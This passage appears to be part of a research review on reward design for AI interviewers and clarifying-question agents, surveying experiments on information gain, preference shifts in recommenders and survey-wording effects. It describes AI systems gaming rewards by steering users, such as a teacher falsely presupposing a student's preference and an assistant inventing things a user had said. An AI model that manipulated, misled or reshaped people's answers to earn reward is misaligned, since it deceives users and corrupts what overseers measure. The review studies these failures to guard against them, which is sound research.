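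Dropping the second term would cause a different problem. *SPELL* (2025) trains a language model partly on questions it writes for itself, and rewards questions that it answers correctly about half the time. This makes sense for training, because the model learns most from problems at the edge of its ability. But an interviewer rewarded in the same way could earn its reward by asking people about things they have no settled opinion on.

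Information gain and the baseline version of the held-out score rank questions identically if they share a target and the predictor's probabilities are right. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the value of an experiment as the improvement in a forecaster's score over the forecast made beforehand. Under the logarithmic score, that improvement is the information gain, as when the diagnostic question raises the baseline score from −0.693 to −0.325. The two objectives differ when a model measures the gain by its own confidence, because it can then earn a reward for becoming certain of something false, as one version of Wan and colleagues' curiosity reward allowed.

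A developer who knows the true target during training can avoid that problem by rewarding each question for how much its answer raises the probability of that target. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this for a shopping assistant. In one example, a simulated customer wants to exchange sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange gets a predictable yes and a reward of −0.05. Asking how they want to pay gets the gift card number and a reward of 0.65. An asked-answer score would probably reverse that ranking, since a yes is much easier to predict than a card number.

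Information gain also depends on the target. De Lima and Yang (2026) point out in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* that asking job candidates whether they would relocate and whether they prefer coffee to tea can each yield one bit, though a recruiter cares far more about the first. Held-out scores have the same limitation, because if a developer fills the held-out set with questions about drinks, the interviewer will ask about drinks.

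### The fixed-respondent assumption

All of this assumes that a question can reveal the target but not alter it. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that the starting beliefs about the target are "usually assumed to be independent of our chosen design". That is reasonable for a physical constant, which stays the same whichever instrument is used to measure it. The shopping-assistant paper makes the same assumption about a person when it derives its reward, on the grounds that "the user's intent is fixed before the question is asked". This seems safe for a gift card number, but much less safe for whether Dana wants to leave her job.

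If the assumption fails, a careless version of information gain rewards steering. Suppose a developer measures the uncertainty about what Dana would currently say about the transfer, before and after the interview. The leading question reduces that uncertainty from 0.693 to 0.199 nats, a fall of about 0.49, compared with 0.368 for the diagnostic question. The predictor learned nothing about Dana's original view from her reply, but the measured gain includes the change in her view as if it were learning.

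One partial repair is to take the first measurement between the question and the reply. By then the leading question has already had its effect, so the reply adds nothing and the gain returns to zero. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use a reward of this form for a different purpose, which is to train a model to ask for missing details before answering questions about financial tables and other texts. A second model estimates the probability of the correct answer twice, once from the whole conversation and once with only the user's reply removed. They keep this second model frozen so that the reward doesn't drift as the trained model changes. The correct answer comes from a dataset, so their system can't change it anyway.

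If the interviewer can influence the answer it is graded on predicting, this fix would still miss steering that works through the reply. Dana might say yes to be polite, then stand by it later to avoid contradicting herself. Her reply would then help predict her later answer, even though neither reflected what she thought beforehand.

### Adaptive elicitation from past answers

Wang and colleagues apply information gain to opinion polls and school tests without an explicit theory of what people are like. They reason that someone who knew a person's answers to every possible question would have nothing left to learn about that person, apart from noise. They therefore measure uncertainty about the person as uncertainty about the answers they haven't seen.

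They fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open language model, on records in which each person has answered many questions. The model is trained to predict each answer from that person's other answers. The updates use only the answers, so it learns to predict replies without learning to write or choose questions.

A separate procedure chooses each new person's questions from a list of candidates, aiming to reduce the model's uncertainty about a set of target questions. For each candidate question, the model simulates possible answers, adds each one to the person's history, and recalculates its uncertainty about the targets. The procedure asks the question that reduces this uncertainty most on average, records the real answer, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that, if each additional answer brings diminishing returns, choosing one question at a time captures at least 63% of the information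 in the best possible set. A slower version simulates several questions ahead, so it can pick a question that is useful mainly for the follow-ups it allows.

The opinion polling experiment used OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on political issues with answers from real survey respondents. Each trial used 20 candidate questions, 5 target questions and a respondent whom the model had not trained on. After four questions, the system predicted 59.9% of the target answers correctly. A model with a different kind of fine-tuning, which picked questions similar to the targets, reached 50.2%. The original Llama model with randomly chosen questions reached 40.9%.

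These gaps combine the effects of better prediction and better questions, since the three systems differ in both. Prediction probably accounts for much of the lead over the other fine-tuned model, because the lead was 9.5 percentage points with 10 candidates and 10.6 with 25, even though there is less to gain from choosing well among 10.

To isolate the effect of question choice, Wang and colleagues used the same trained model to compare choosing questions by information gain with choosing them at random. Information gain did better, especially for unusual answers. On OpinionQA, its relative advantage was about five times as large for target answers that fewer than 30% of people gave as for all targets. But information gain needs a good predictor. In a game of Twenty Questions, using it with the original Llama model reduced accuracy on the hardest targets by almost 15% compared with random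 questions.

The method assumes that each answer depends only on the question and on a hidden trait that no question can change, such as the person's political outlook or skill at mathematics. Wang and colleagues also assume that the order of earlier questions doesn't affect an answer, and they shuffle the order during training. If an early question about crime changed how people answered a later one about immigration, the shuffled records would no longer show which came first. The model could learn that the two answers are correlated, but not that one question had influenced the other.

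Using recorded answers, as in the first stage of Gwern's proposal, limits the interviewer's incentive to steer. The target answers are also recorded, so the test in effect scores predictions against held-out baseline answers.

That protection weakens once the system talks to real people and its developer grades it on what they say next. Wang and colleagues say they aim to predict future answers, which in live use would come after the interview. If a tutoring service asks a student about decimals, the student might look up the method and get the later questions right. That would be good for the student, but the same scoring would also reward an interviewer for making survey respondents' later opinions more uniform.

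### Rewards in recent training experiments

Most of the rewards used to train question-asking models in 2025 and 2026 also have a fixed target. Many are closest to a held-out score against baseline answers, because they measure how well the model recovers facts written down before the conversation, usually by counting the recovered facts rather than grading probability forecasts.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) start with a detailed description of an image, remove some of the details, and turn the rest into a short request. The assistant questions a simulated user who knows the full description, and its reward is the share of the missing details that it recovers. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped participants match reference images more closely, with fewer questions. Because the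 participants had an image to match, the assistant had little room to change what they wanted.

*Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward, which is 1 if the simulated user would need at least one hidden sentence to answer the question and 0 otherwise. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* counts the hidden facts each question reveals and adds an estimate of how complete the final answer will be. Neither method rewards predictable replies, and a question about something already known scores nothing or uses up a turn.

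Other rewards are closer to information gain, including those used for the shopping assistant, in Li and colleagues' system, and in *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation*, where the simulated users always tell the truth. InfoPO, as Li and colleagues describe it, rewards a reply for changing what the agent does next, so it has no fixed target.

*RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn for how much of the remaining distance to the user's true information it closes. The simulated users withhold facts that could harm them, and the model learns which style of questioning gets those facts out. It can choose adversarial styles. A fixed target removes the reward for changing the facts, but here it also rewards the model for getting people to reveal things they would rather keep private.

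*Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents* (2026) trains an agent to question attorneys as a judge would, and rewards questions that get relevant, new and brief answers. It doesn't fit any of the four objectives, and the agent makes no forecasts, but its reward, like an asked-answer score, depends on the reply to its question. A question that pushed an attorney into a short, relevant concession would score well even if the attorney didn't mean it.

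Held-out scores have so far been used mainly as tests. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) uses interviews to build a "digital twin" of each participant, a language model that imitates that person. It compares the twin's answers with the participant's responses to real advertisements, mailers and marketing claims. If a company rewarded the interviewer for a close match, the interviewer could gain by making people uniformly keen on the brand before they saw the advertisements. Recording their responses before the interview would prevent this.

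In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) train a model to predict what people say next, which is the forecasting half of an asked-answer score. They use existing conversations between people, so the model can't influence the replies. They found that rewarding predictions that another language model judged similar to the real reply raised the judge's ratings but lowered the probability the model gave to what people had actually said.

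*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the published training method closest to a full asked-answer score. The assistant drafts a response, privately predicts how the user will reply, and revises the draft until it expects the user to be satisfied or runs out of attempts. Training uses the logarithmic score, raising the probability that the assistant gives to the simulated user's actual reply. Accuracy on shared mathematics problems was 79.6% with this method and 74.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the prediction training without changing the reward also reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% on coding tasks and 17% on writing tasks.

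Zeng and colleagues keep prediction out of the reward, so the assistant has no incentive to make replies predictable. It is rewarded for completing the task, with a small penalty for the number and length of messages. Prediction training improves its forecasts of whatever the user says, but doesn't reinforce conversations in which the user was easy to forecast. The assistant also makes no prediction when it asks a clarifying question. A developer who added forecasts to those turns and rewarded the assistant for accurate ones would be training an interviewer on an asked-answer score.

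## Experiments with simulated users

Researchers can specify a simulated user's preferences before a conversation starts, then check whether a model discovered them or changed them. The published experiments come close to training an interviewer model, but some of the systems choose news articles instead of questions, and others are rewarded for working out a person's type or needs instead of predicting replies.

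### Early tests of hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tasks, which they call unit tests, to check whether a training method reveals an incentive that its designers meant to keep hidden. In both, a learner can give up some reward now to change what it faces next, and it passes if it ignores that opportunity.

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, and the penalty is the squared error, so the best prediction for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first normally has a variance of σ², but it is exactly zero if the learner's last prediction for the second number was above 0.5. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error on the second number and removes σ² from the next error on the first. If σ² is more than 0.25, deliberately mispredicting lowers the learner's total error.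 An interviewer would make a similar trade if it asked Dana what bothers her most about her job, accepting a poor forecast of that reply to make her next few answers easier to predict.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
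| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the learner half a point more in the current round but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only its current-round score, so it should always defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the learner is accepting a lower score now to improve its future circumstances.

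Learners with ordinary training almost never failed either test. Population-based training, which periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, often made them fail, even though the score was the same. Failures were more common in large populations and when the copying happened often.

One explanation is that copying rewards results that build up over several rounds. But learners also failed when the copying happened after every round, so Krueger and colleagues suggest a second mechanism. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, and the benefit it collects from that earlier cooperation makes cooperating now look better than it is. They found the same problem in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move from past rewards. The Q-learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only when they gave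 it a particular opening state and an artificial first memory. A similar correlation could arise in an interview. A model that asks a leading question has probably asked several already, so its respondent may be unusually easy to predict by then.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and they all move to a different copy after each step. A learner that improves its surroundings therefore leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learner mostly cooperated. The remaining failures were worst in a population of ten with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

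It didn't work in the more realistic news simulation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender predicted which article a visitor would click and put it at the top of the page. Seeing the article increased the visitor's interest in its topic and changed how likely that type of user was to come back. Every recommender therefore changed its users to some extent, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user was left. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. Among weaker ones it produced less, so a test on a weak model could miss the problem.

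Context swapping made no clear difference to how fast or how far the users changed. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another. Real respondents differ from the start, so an interviewer would have the same difficulty. Swapping also removes only the delayed benefits of influence, so, like short-sighted training, it wouldn't hide the incentive to ask leading questions.

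### Penalising changes in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built simulated users whose choices were easier to predict under some preferences than others. Each preference was a direction on a circle. In some directions users chose almost at random, while in others they reliably picked the item that suited them best. A recommender could get more engagement from the reliable users, so it had an incentive to move users towards the preferences that made choices predictable. Users also drifted towards whatever preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy.

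One recommender learned to maximise engagement at the next step, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole interaction. Both pushed users' preferences towards the same region, and the long-term recommender pushed much harder. Carroll and colleagues then trained new versions with a different reward, which gave equal weight to three measures of the same recommendations:

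- how well they suited the user's current preferences
- how well they would have suited the user's initial preferences
- how well they would have suited the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that chose items at random

The third set, called "natural" preferences, is used because people's tastes change anyway. The results below are totals for each measure, averaged over 1,000 simulated interactions.

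| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, new reward | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, new reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender was the best of the four by the usual measure, but its users had changed so much that their original selves would have got nothing from what it showed them. The new reward reduced its engagement by about 30% and removed most of the damage.

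A developer could grade an interviewer in a similar way, checking its forecasts against answers given before the interview and answers from people who had been asked neutral questions. The table relies on users' true preferences, which are known only in a simulation, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer preferences from 7,500 records of what users had seen and chosen. When they used this model for both training and evaluation, it still ranked the recommender with the new reward above the one without it. But it gave the harmful recommender a combined score of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, while its estimate for the safer one was nearly right (15.15 against 15.52). If a developer's simulated respondents had the same bias, they would make an interviewer that steers respondents look safer than it was.

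Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a reinforcement learner would act on the incentive to shift preferences, and they say that a learner in a real setting won't necessarily do so. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often recommenders shift preferences in practice.

### A teacher that changed its students' stated preference

The teacher in Wan and colleagues' experiment is closer to an interviewer because it influences a conversation that another model then interprets. Wan and colleagues randomly assigned each simulated student a preference for stories or hands-on activities. A 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model played the student. Another Gemma model of that size scored the quality of the conversation without considering the student's type. After every turn, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model estimated the probability of each student type. This classifier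 stayed fixed during training. The researchers turned its estimates into a second reward, multiplied it by nine, and added it to the quality reward.

They tried several versions of the second reward. Let p(u) be the classifier's probability for type u, u* the type they had assigned, and N the number of types, here two. The accuracy reward is

p(u*) − 1/N

and the entropy reward is

Σ p(u) ln p(u) + ln N

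The second formula doesn't contain u*. Apart from the constant ln N, it is the same as the expected logarithmic score of an honest forecaster, so it is the version closest to an asked-answer score. The table shows the value each reward would have for a student assigned to stories, including a logarithmic version of accuracy, ln p(u*) + ln N, which Wan and colleagues also used.

| Classifier's estimate | Entropy reward | Accuracy reward | Log accuracy reward |
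|---|---|---|---|
| 95% stories | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.642 |
| 50% each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% hands-on | 0.495 | −0.45 | −2.303 |

Wan and colleagues then had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, compare pairs of conversations and pick the one that suited the student better. The next table shows how often each teacher beat a baseline teacher trained only on the quality reward. The last column comes from separate comparisons of general conversation quality. "Gain" means the teacher earned a reward for improvement since the previous turn, instead of for the level at each turn.

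| Second reward | Suited story students | Suited hands-on students | Average | Better quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy | 94% | 56.5% | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| Gain in log accuracy | 94.5% | 53.5% | 74% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy | 66.5% | 59.5% | 63% | 40.5% |
| Change in the classifier's estimate | 66.5% | 81.5% | 74% | 33% |
| Entropy | 0.5% | 96% | 48.25% | 64.75% |

The entropy teacher almost always suited hands-on students better than the baseline did and almost never suited story students better, presumably because it gave everyone hands-on lessons. Its average across both groups was 48.25%, which makes it look about as good as the baseline. It also had the highest average score for general quality, and beat the baseline on that measure in 65.5% of conversations with story students. A developer who looked only at the two averages might well have released it.

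This teacher produced the sample dialogue described earlier, in which it tells a student who loves stories that it prefers hands-on learning "too". The teacher then has the student build a model heart out of playdough, a pump and a balloon, and by the end the student calls this the best class ever. The classifier would have good reason to be confident that this student likes hands-on activities. The teacher's "too" works like a leading question, because it falsely presupposes that the student prefers hands-on learning and leaves the student to object.

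### What caused the failure

Wan and colleagues' explanation, that the quality reward ignored the student's type, has some merit. The entropy reward is the same for discovering that a student likes stories as for persuading that student to like experiments. If the quality scorer slightly preferred lessons with experiments, that could have been enough to favor persuasion.

But the quality reward can't be the whole explanation. The baseline teacher had only that reward, yet it suited story students better than the entropy teacher in 99.5% of comparisons, so adding the entropy reward made the problem much worse. The teachers with accuracy rewards had the same quality reward and simulated student, and they beat the baseline with both types of student. Changing only the second reward, from entropy to accuracy, therefore removed most of the problem, which is the study's best evidence that rewarding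 certainty contributed to it.

The teacher rewarded for changing the classifier's estimate also had a reward that didn't use the student's true type, but it beat the baseline with both kinds of student. Its results were still skewed in the same direction as the entropy teacher's. In direct comparisons with the gain-in-accuracy teacher, it won 83.5% of the time with hands-on students and 8% with story students. A reward that doesn't use the true type seems to allow this kind of failure without always causing it in full.

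The simulated student's behavior probably affected the result too. If the student had kept asking for stories, the classifier would have seen conflicting evidence and the teacher would have earned less. The student didn't accept every suggestion. In a sample from the gain-in-log-accuracy teacher, the student is offered a hands-on activity and says it usually learns better through stories or games, and the teacher then asks an open question about how it likes to learn. Wan and colleagues didn't vary how stubborn the student was, so we can't tell how much of the result depends on it.

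How they chose the final models may also have added some pressure. For each teacher, they took the saved versions with the highest second reward and kept the one with the best conversation quality. For the entropy teacher, this selected for a confident classifier, which training had already rewarded.

The accuracy reward helped because Wan and colleagues fixed the right answer, the student's type, before the conversation began. If the teacher talks a student who prefers stories into experiments, the classifier moves towards the wrong type and the teacher loses reward. The teacher rewarded for gain in accuracy instead learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn. A real respondent has no assigned type, so a developer would need a baseline answer in its place. Even then, a teacher could earn reward by pushing a student who mildly preferred hands-on work to state that preference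 more strongly.

### Whether reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to help a model learn faster. Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that potential-based shaping, one form of this, doesn't change which behaviour is best. If the theorem applied to their teachers, the gain versions of the reward couldn't create a lasting incentive to steer.

The theorem starts with a function φ, the potential, which assigns a value to the current estimate of the student's type. Write b₀ for the estimate at the start and b_t for the estimate after turn t. If γ is the discount applied to each later turn, the extra reward for a turn is

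γφ(b_{t+1}) − φ(b_t)

Over a conversation of T turns, almost everything cancels, and the discounted total is

γ^T φ(b_T) − φ(b₀)

The teacher cannot change the second term, because it depends only on the starting estimate. The teacher can influence the first term through the final estimate, so the theorem holds only if that term disappears. This happens if the conversation goes on forever and γ is less than 1, or if the designers set the potential to zero when the conversation ends.

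Wan and colleagues' published reward formulas define the gain in accuracy as the new accuracy minus the old one, without a discount or a final adjustment, so the gains over a whole conversation add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy. Suppose one teacher scores 1.0 for quality and leaves the classifier at 50%, while another scores 0.8 and brings it to 95%. The first is better by the original reward, which counts only quality. Adding the accuracy gain multiplied by nine brings the totals to 1.0 and 4.85, so the best policy changes.

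This change was probably useful for the accuracy reward. The quality reward ignored the student's type, so an addition that really left the best policy unchanged would have given the teacher no lasting reason to adapt to each student. But a gain version of the entropy reward would add up to the final certainty in the same way and still reward steering. The entropy teacher in the results appears to have had the other version, which rewards certainty at every turn. Wan and colleagues say the theorem doesn't cover that version.

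The results show one clear advantage of rewarding gains. Teachers rewarded for accuracy at every turn learned to prolong conversations because each extra turn earned another reward. A developer who added up an interviewer's scores could have the opposite problem. Logarithmic scores are never positive, so every question with an uncertain answer would lower the total, and the model would score best by stopping early.

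### Rewarding replies that change the next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward an assistant for asking questions whose answers it goes on to use. The assistant asks something, the simulated user replies, and the assistant takes its next action. The training program then replaces the user's reply with the words "No information found" and recalculates how likely the assistant would have been to take that same action. The reward is the average, over the tokens in the action (the words or pieces of words that the model produces), of

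ln P(token | history, reply) − ln P(token | history, placeholder)

If a customer's order number allows the assistant to look up the order, getting the number makes the lookup much more likely, so the question that elicited it earns a high reward. Kong and colleagues combine this question reward with a reward for completing the task. They sample five conversations for each request and give the question reward more weight when all five have similar results, because the task reward then provides little training signal.

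The assistant might learn to ask broad questions that produce long, rambling replies. One experiment checked for this by comparing targeted questions, which ask for a specific piece of relevant information such as a customer number, with generic ones such as "Could you tell me more?" A second check made the same comparison on a version of the system with a fixed weight on the question reward.

| Measure | Full system | Fixed weight |
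|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the top-earning 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the top-earning 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted questions | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward, generic questions | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between reward and response length | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Targeted minus generic reward, at similar response lengths | 0.319 | −0.055 |
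| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

The full system mostly rewarded targeted questions, while the fixed-weight version gave slightly more reward for generic ones and held longer conversations. This is good evidence that adjusting the weight prevents one way of exploiting the reward. It doesn't show whether the adjustment prevents leading questions, because a leading question can be highly targeted. "You'd prefer the cheaper flight, wouldn't you?" asks for a specific, relevant preference, so the check would count it as a success. A test for steering has to at least examine the wording. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a simulation for evaluating AI interviewers, uses a language model to judge whether each thing the interviewer says is a leading question.

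The way Kong and colleagues calculate the reward also differs from the theory behind it. They prove that its expected value equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the assistant's next action, so a reply that everyone could have predicted should earn no reward. But the proof compares the action's probability after the actual reply with its average probability over all the replies the user might have given, whereas the training program replaces that average with the action's probability after the placeholder. If every user says yes to the question about the cheaper flight, and the assistant then books it with 90% probability, the average over possible replies is also 90% and the theoretical reward is zero. But if the assistant would book the flight only 30% of the time after reading the placeholder "No information found", the calculated reward for a one-token action is ln(0.9/0.3),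 or about 1.10. Kong and colleagues got similar values from four different placeholders, but that shows only that the placeholder's exact wording matters little.

In one of the training tasks, the assistant had to argue a simulated user towards a chosen position. Training raised one model's score on this task from 0.289 to 0.535 and another's from 0.452 to 0.556. The result shows that reinforcement learning on simulated users can make a model better at changing what those users say. The models weren't exploiting anything, because persuasion was the goal of the task.

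### Invented statements

In the newest example of this kind, an assistant made false claims about what the user had said. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, studied assistants that can ask five questions before answering a medical, mathematical or general reasoning problem. The questions are about how the user wants the answer explained, for example in how much detail. When the simulated user was cooperative and elaborated on each reply, an assistant trained with reinforcement learning started to make up things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulated user went along with them.

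Wan and colleagues' entropy teacher did something similar with the word "too". In both cases the model slipped a false statement about the simulated user into the conversation, and the user didn't correct it. Bose and colleagues' assistant aimed to give an answer that suited the user and earned no reward for predicting replies, so this behaviour can still occur with a sensible goal when the simulated user is too obliging.

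Bose and colleagues ran their main comparison with a passive simulated user, which gives minimal answers and volunteers nothing. They compared the reinforcement-learning assistant with their own system, which first learns from complete records how people's preferences go together and then picks each question by information gain. The information-gain system's answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the reinforcement-learning assistant. When two users answered a question differently, the information-gain system changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases, while the reinforcement-learning assistant did so in 0% to 28%. As with the adaptive polling system described earlier, training does not reward the information-gain system for changing a reply.

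*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* compares two rewards for clarifying questions. One measured how much the exchange raised the probability of the user's true goal, and the other measured only how probable the goal was afterwards. The second reward gives credit even for goals that were already obvious before any questions. An assistant trained on it asked for clarification 2.4 times per task instead of 1.3. Its average success rate was 12.8%, compared with 17.8% for the first reward and 15.4% with no clarifying questions. This resembles an interviewer choosing questions whose answers are easy to predict, although the assistant was trying to identify a goal, not predict an answer.

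### How far simulated users can stand in for people

Several of these fixes work by making the simulated user harder to influence. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), for example, the simulated user looks for each answer in a fixed profile and says "I don't know" if it isn't there. Leading questions have little effect on such a user's answers, so training is less likely to reinforce them.

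A simulated user who never gives way also hides the incentive to steer, in Krueger and colleagues' terms. A model that behaves well with such a user may do so only because it never learned that steering works. If the developer then keeps training it on conversations with real people, some of whom can be led, this may reveal the incentive. An overly agreeable simulated user can instead make steering look easier than it would be with people. To learn which kind of simulated user is closer to real people, a researcher would have to ask both people and simulated users the same leading questions and compare how often their answers change.

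Newer simulated users imitate people more closely. *MIMESIS* (2026) learns from the human side of real conversations with AI assistants and produces private reasoning before each message. If that reasoning reliably reflects what drives the message, it might help a researcher tell a changed belief from a polite reply. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulated user to write replies that a language-model judge can't tell apart from the real user's. But a simulated user that sounds like a person in ordinary conversation may not respond to pressure like one.

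Training a simulated user to earn high ratings from a judge can make it more agreeable. Gandhi and colleagues trained models on a judge's similarity ratings, and the models became worse at predicting people's real replies. They also wrote long, over-accommodating replies full of needless affirmations, which human raters never preferred to the real ones. A simulated respondent with those habits would be easy to sway with a leading question.

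Simulated users can also be too easy to understand. Each simulated student in Wan and colleagues' study had one of two types and often announced it in the first reply, so an honest question helped immediately. By contrast, the hour-long interviews in Su and colleagues' study didn't measurably help predict real adults' choices, and the margins of error ruled out any gain above about three percentage points. Simulated students who state their preferences at once may therefore make honest questioning look more competitive with steering than it would be in practice.

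## Experiments on how human questioners change answers

Psychologists and survey researchers have measured for decades how much questions can influence people's answers. Nobody graded the questioners in these experiments on predicting the answers, so the results show the effect of the questions but not how such grading would change a questioner's behavior.

Most of the experiments report a shift in the average answer, which doesn't necessarily make answers easier to predict. Suppose 10% of people would normally say yes to something, and a loaded question raises that to 40%. The answers are now harder to predict because they are closer to an even split. A shift helps a forecaster only if it leaves the answers more lopsided, and in some of the best-known results in this field they became less lopsided.

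### Agreeing with the statement on offer

Survey researchers test the effect of wording with split-ballot experiments, in which random parts of the same sample get different versions of a question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many of these in American surveys during the 1970s and described them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981).

One experiment tested for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In a comparable group given the reverse statement, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. The two figures add up to about 117%, so roughly one person in six would presumably have agreed with whichever statement they were given. When a third group had to choose between the two explanations, about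 46% chose individuals.

This distorts the answers, but a forecaster would gain very little from it. The expected logarithmic score of an honest forecast is −0.690 for a 46/54 split and −0.673 for a 60/40 split, a gain of 0.017. The invented leading question put to Dana improved the score by 0.702, about forty times as much. In *Question and Questionnaire Design* (2010), Krosnick and Presser put the average acquiescence effect across ten studies at about ten percentage points.

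Changing a verb can have a larger effect. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 54% of Americans with an opinion wanted the United States to "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75% said it should not "allow" them. Schuman and Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and still found a gap, although support for a ban had fallen. With Rugg's figures, switching from "forbid" to "allow" raises the interviewer's expected score from −0.690 to −0.562. The two questions describe nearly the same policy, so the most likely explanation is that "forbid" sounds harsh and people without a firm view avoid it. These experiments compare answers given at a single moment, so they can't show whether the wording also changed anyone's opinion.

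### Questions that assume what they are testing

An interviewer can also influence the answers by choosing what to ask. In the first of four studies in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction* (Snyder and Swann, 1978), 58 female students at the University of Minnesota prepared to interview a stranger. Some had to find out whether the stranger was an extravert, and the rest whether she was an introvert. Each student picked 12 questions from a list of 26.

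Student judges had already sorted the list. Eleven were questions that people would usually ask a known extravert, such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Ten suited a known introvert, such as "What things do you dislike about loud parties?" The other five were neutral. Students testing for extraversion or introversion chose more of the questions that matched the trait they were testing for, even when they had no reason to think the stranger was either type.

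In the second study, 40 pairs of students carried out the interview. Twelve judges, who didn't know what the interviewers were testing, listened to six of each interviewee's answers without hearing the questions. They rated interviewees tested for extraversion as more extraverted, confident, poised and energetic than those tested for introversion. On all ten rating scales combined, the reported statistics imply a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. With only 20 interviewees in each group, the true effect could be close to zero or about twice that size.

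This could happen even if everyone answered honestly. Most people have been sociable on some occasions and shy on others, as Snyder and Swann point out, so an introvert who truthfully answers a question about livening up parties will give evidence of extraversion. If Dana's interviewer asks only about the bad days at her job, her answers can all be true and still give the wrong impression of whether she wants to leave.

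In the remaining two studies, the experimenters tried to break the habit. In one, they told some participants that 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extraverts and told others that 23 were. In the other, they offered $25 for the set of questions that would reveal most about the interviewee. Neither the information nor the money made a detectable difference. Only two of the 30 people competing for the money planned to ask equal numbers of extravert and introvert questions, and the experimenters chose the winner between them by coin flip.

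Later work suggests that the list of questions partly explains the Minnesota results. Many of the questions assumed the trait, so they were poor at telling extraverts from introverts, and participants couldn't write better ones. In the early 1980s, Yaacov Trope and Miriam Bassok ran experiments with lists that included more diagnostic questions. People mostly preferred those, whether or not the expected answer would support the hypothesis they were testing. People may therefore be better interviewers than the Minnesota results suggest when good questions are available. A language model can write its own diagnostic questions, but an asked-answer score would discourage it from using them.

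A leading question can mislead an audience before anyone answers it. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) argue in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* that listeners assume a questioner has some basis for asking, and so treat the question as evidence about the respondent. Someone who reads "you must be ready to move on" in Dana's transcript may conclude that the interviewer already knew something about her plans.

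### Interrogators who presume guilt

Police interrogation puts much more pressure on the respondent. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, paired 104 psychology students as interrogators and suspects in a mock theft. Half of the suspects were guilty and half innocent. The researchers led half of the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty and the other half to believe that most were innocent, giving four combinations of 13 pairs each.

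Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pushed harder for a confession. They pushed hardest when the suspect was innocent. In a later review, *On the Psychology of Confessions*, Kassin suggests that innocent people may face this pressure partly because they deny the accusation. An interrogator who is sure of guilt can easily mistake a truthful denial for resistance.

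Kassin and colleagues then played recordings to 78 other students, who heard the interrogator, the suspect or both. The listeners thought suspects sounded more defensive when the interrogator had expected guilt, and were somewhat more likely to judge those suspects guilty. Hill, Memon and McGeorge (2008) also found that presuming guilt affected mock interviewers' behaviour and observers' judgements of the suspects.

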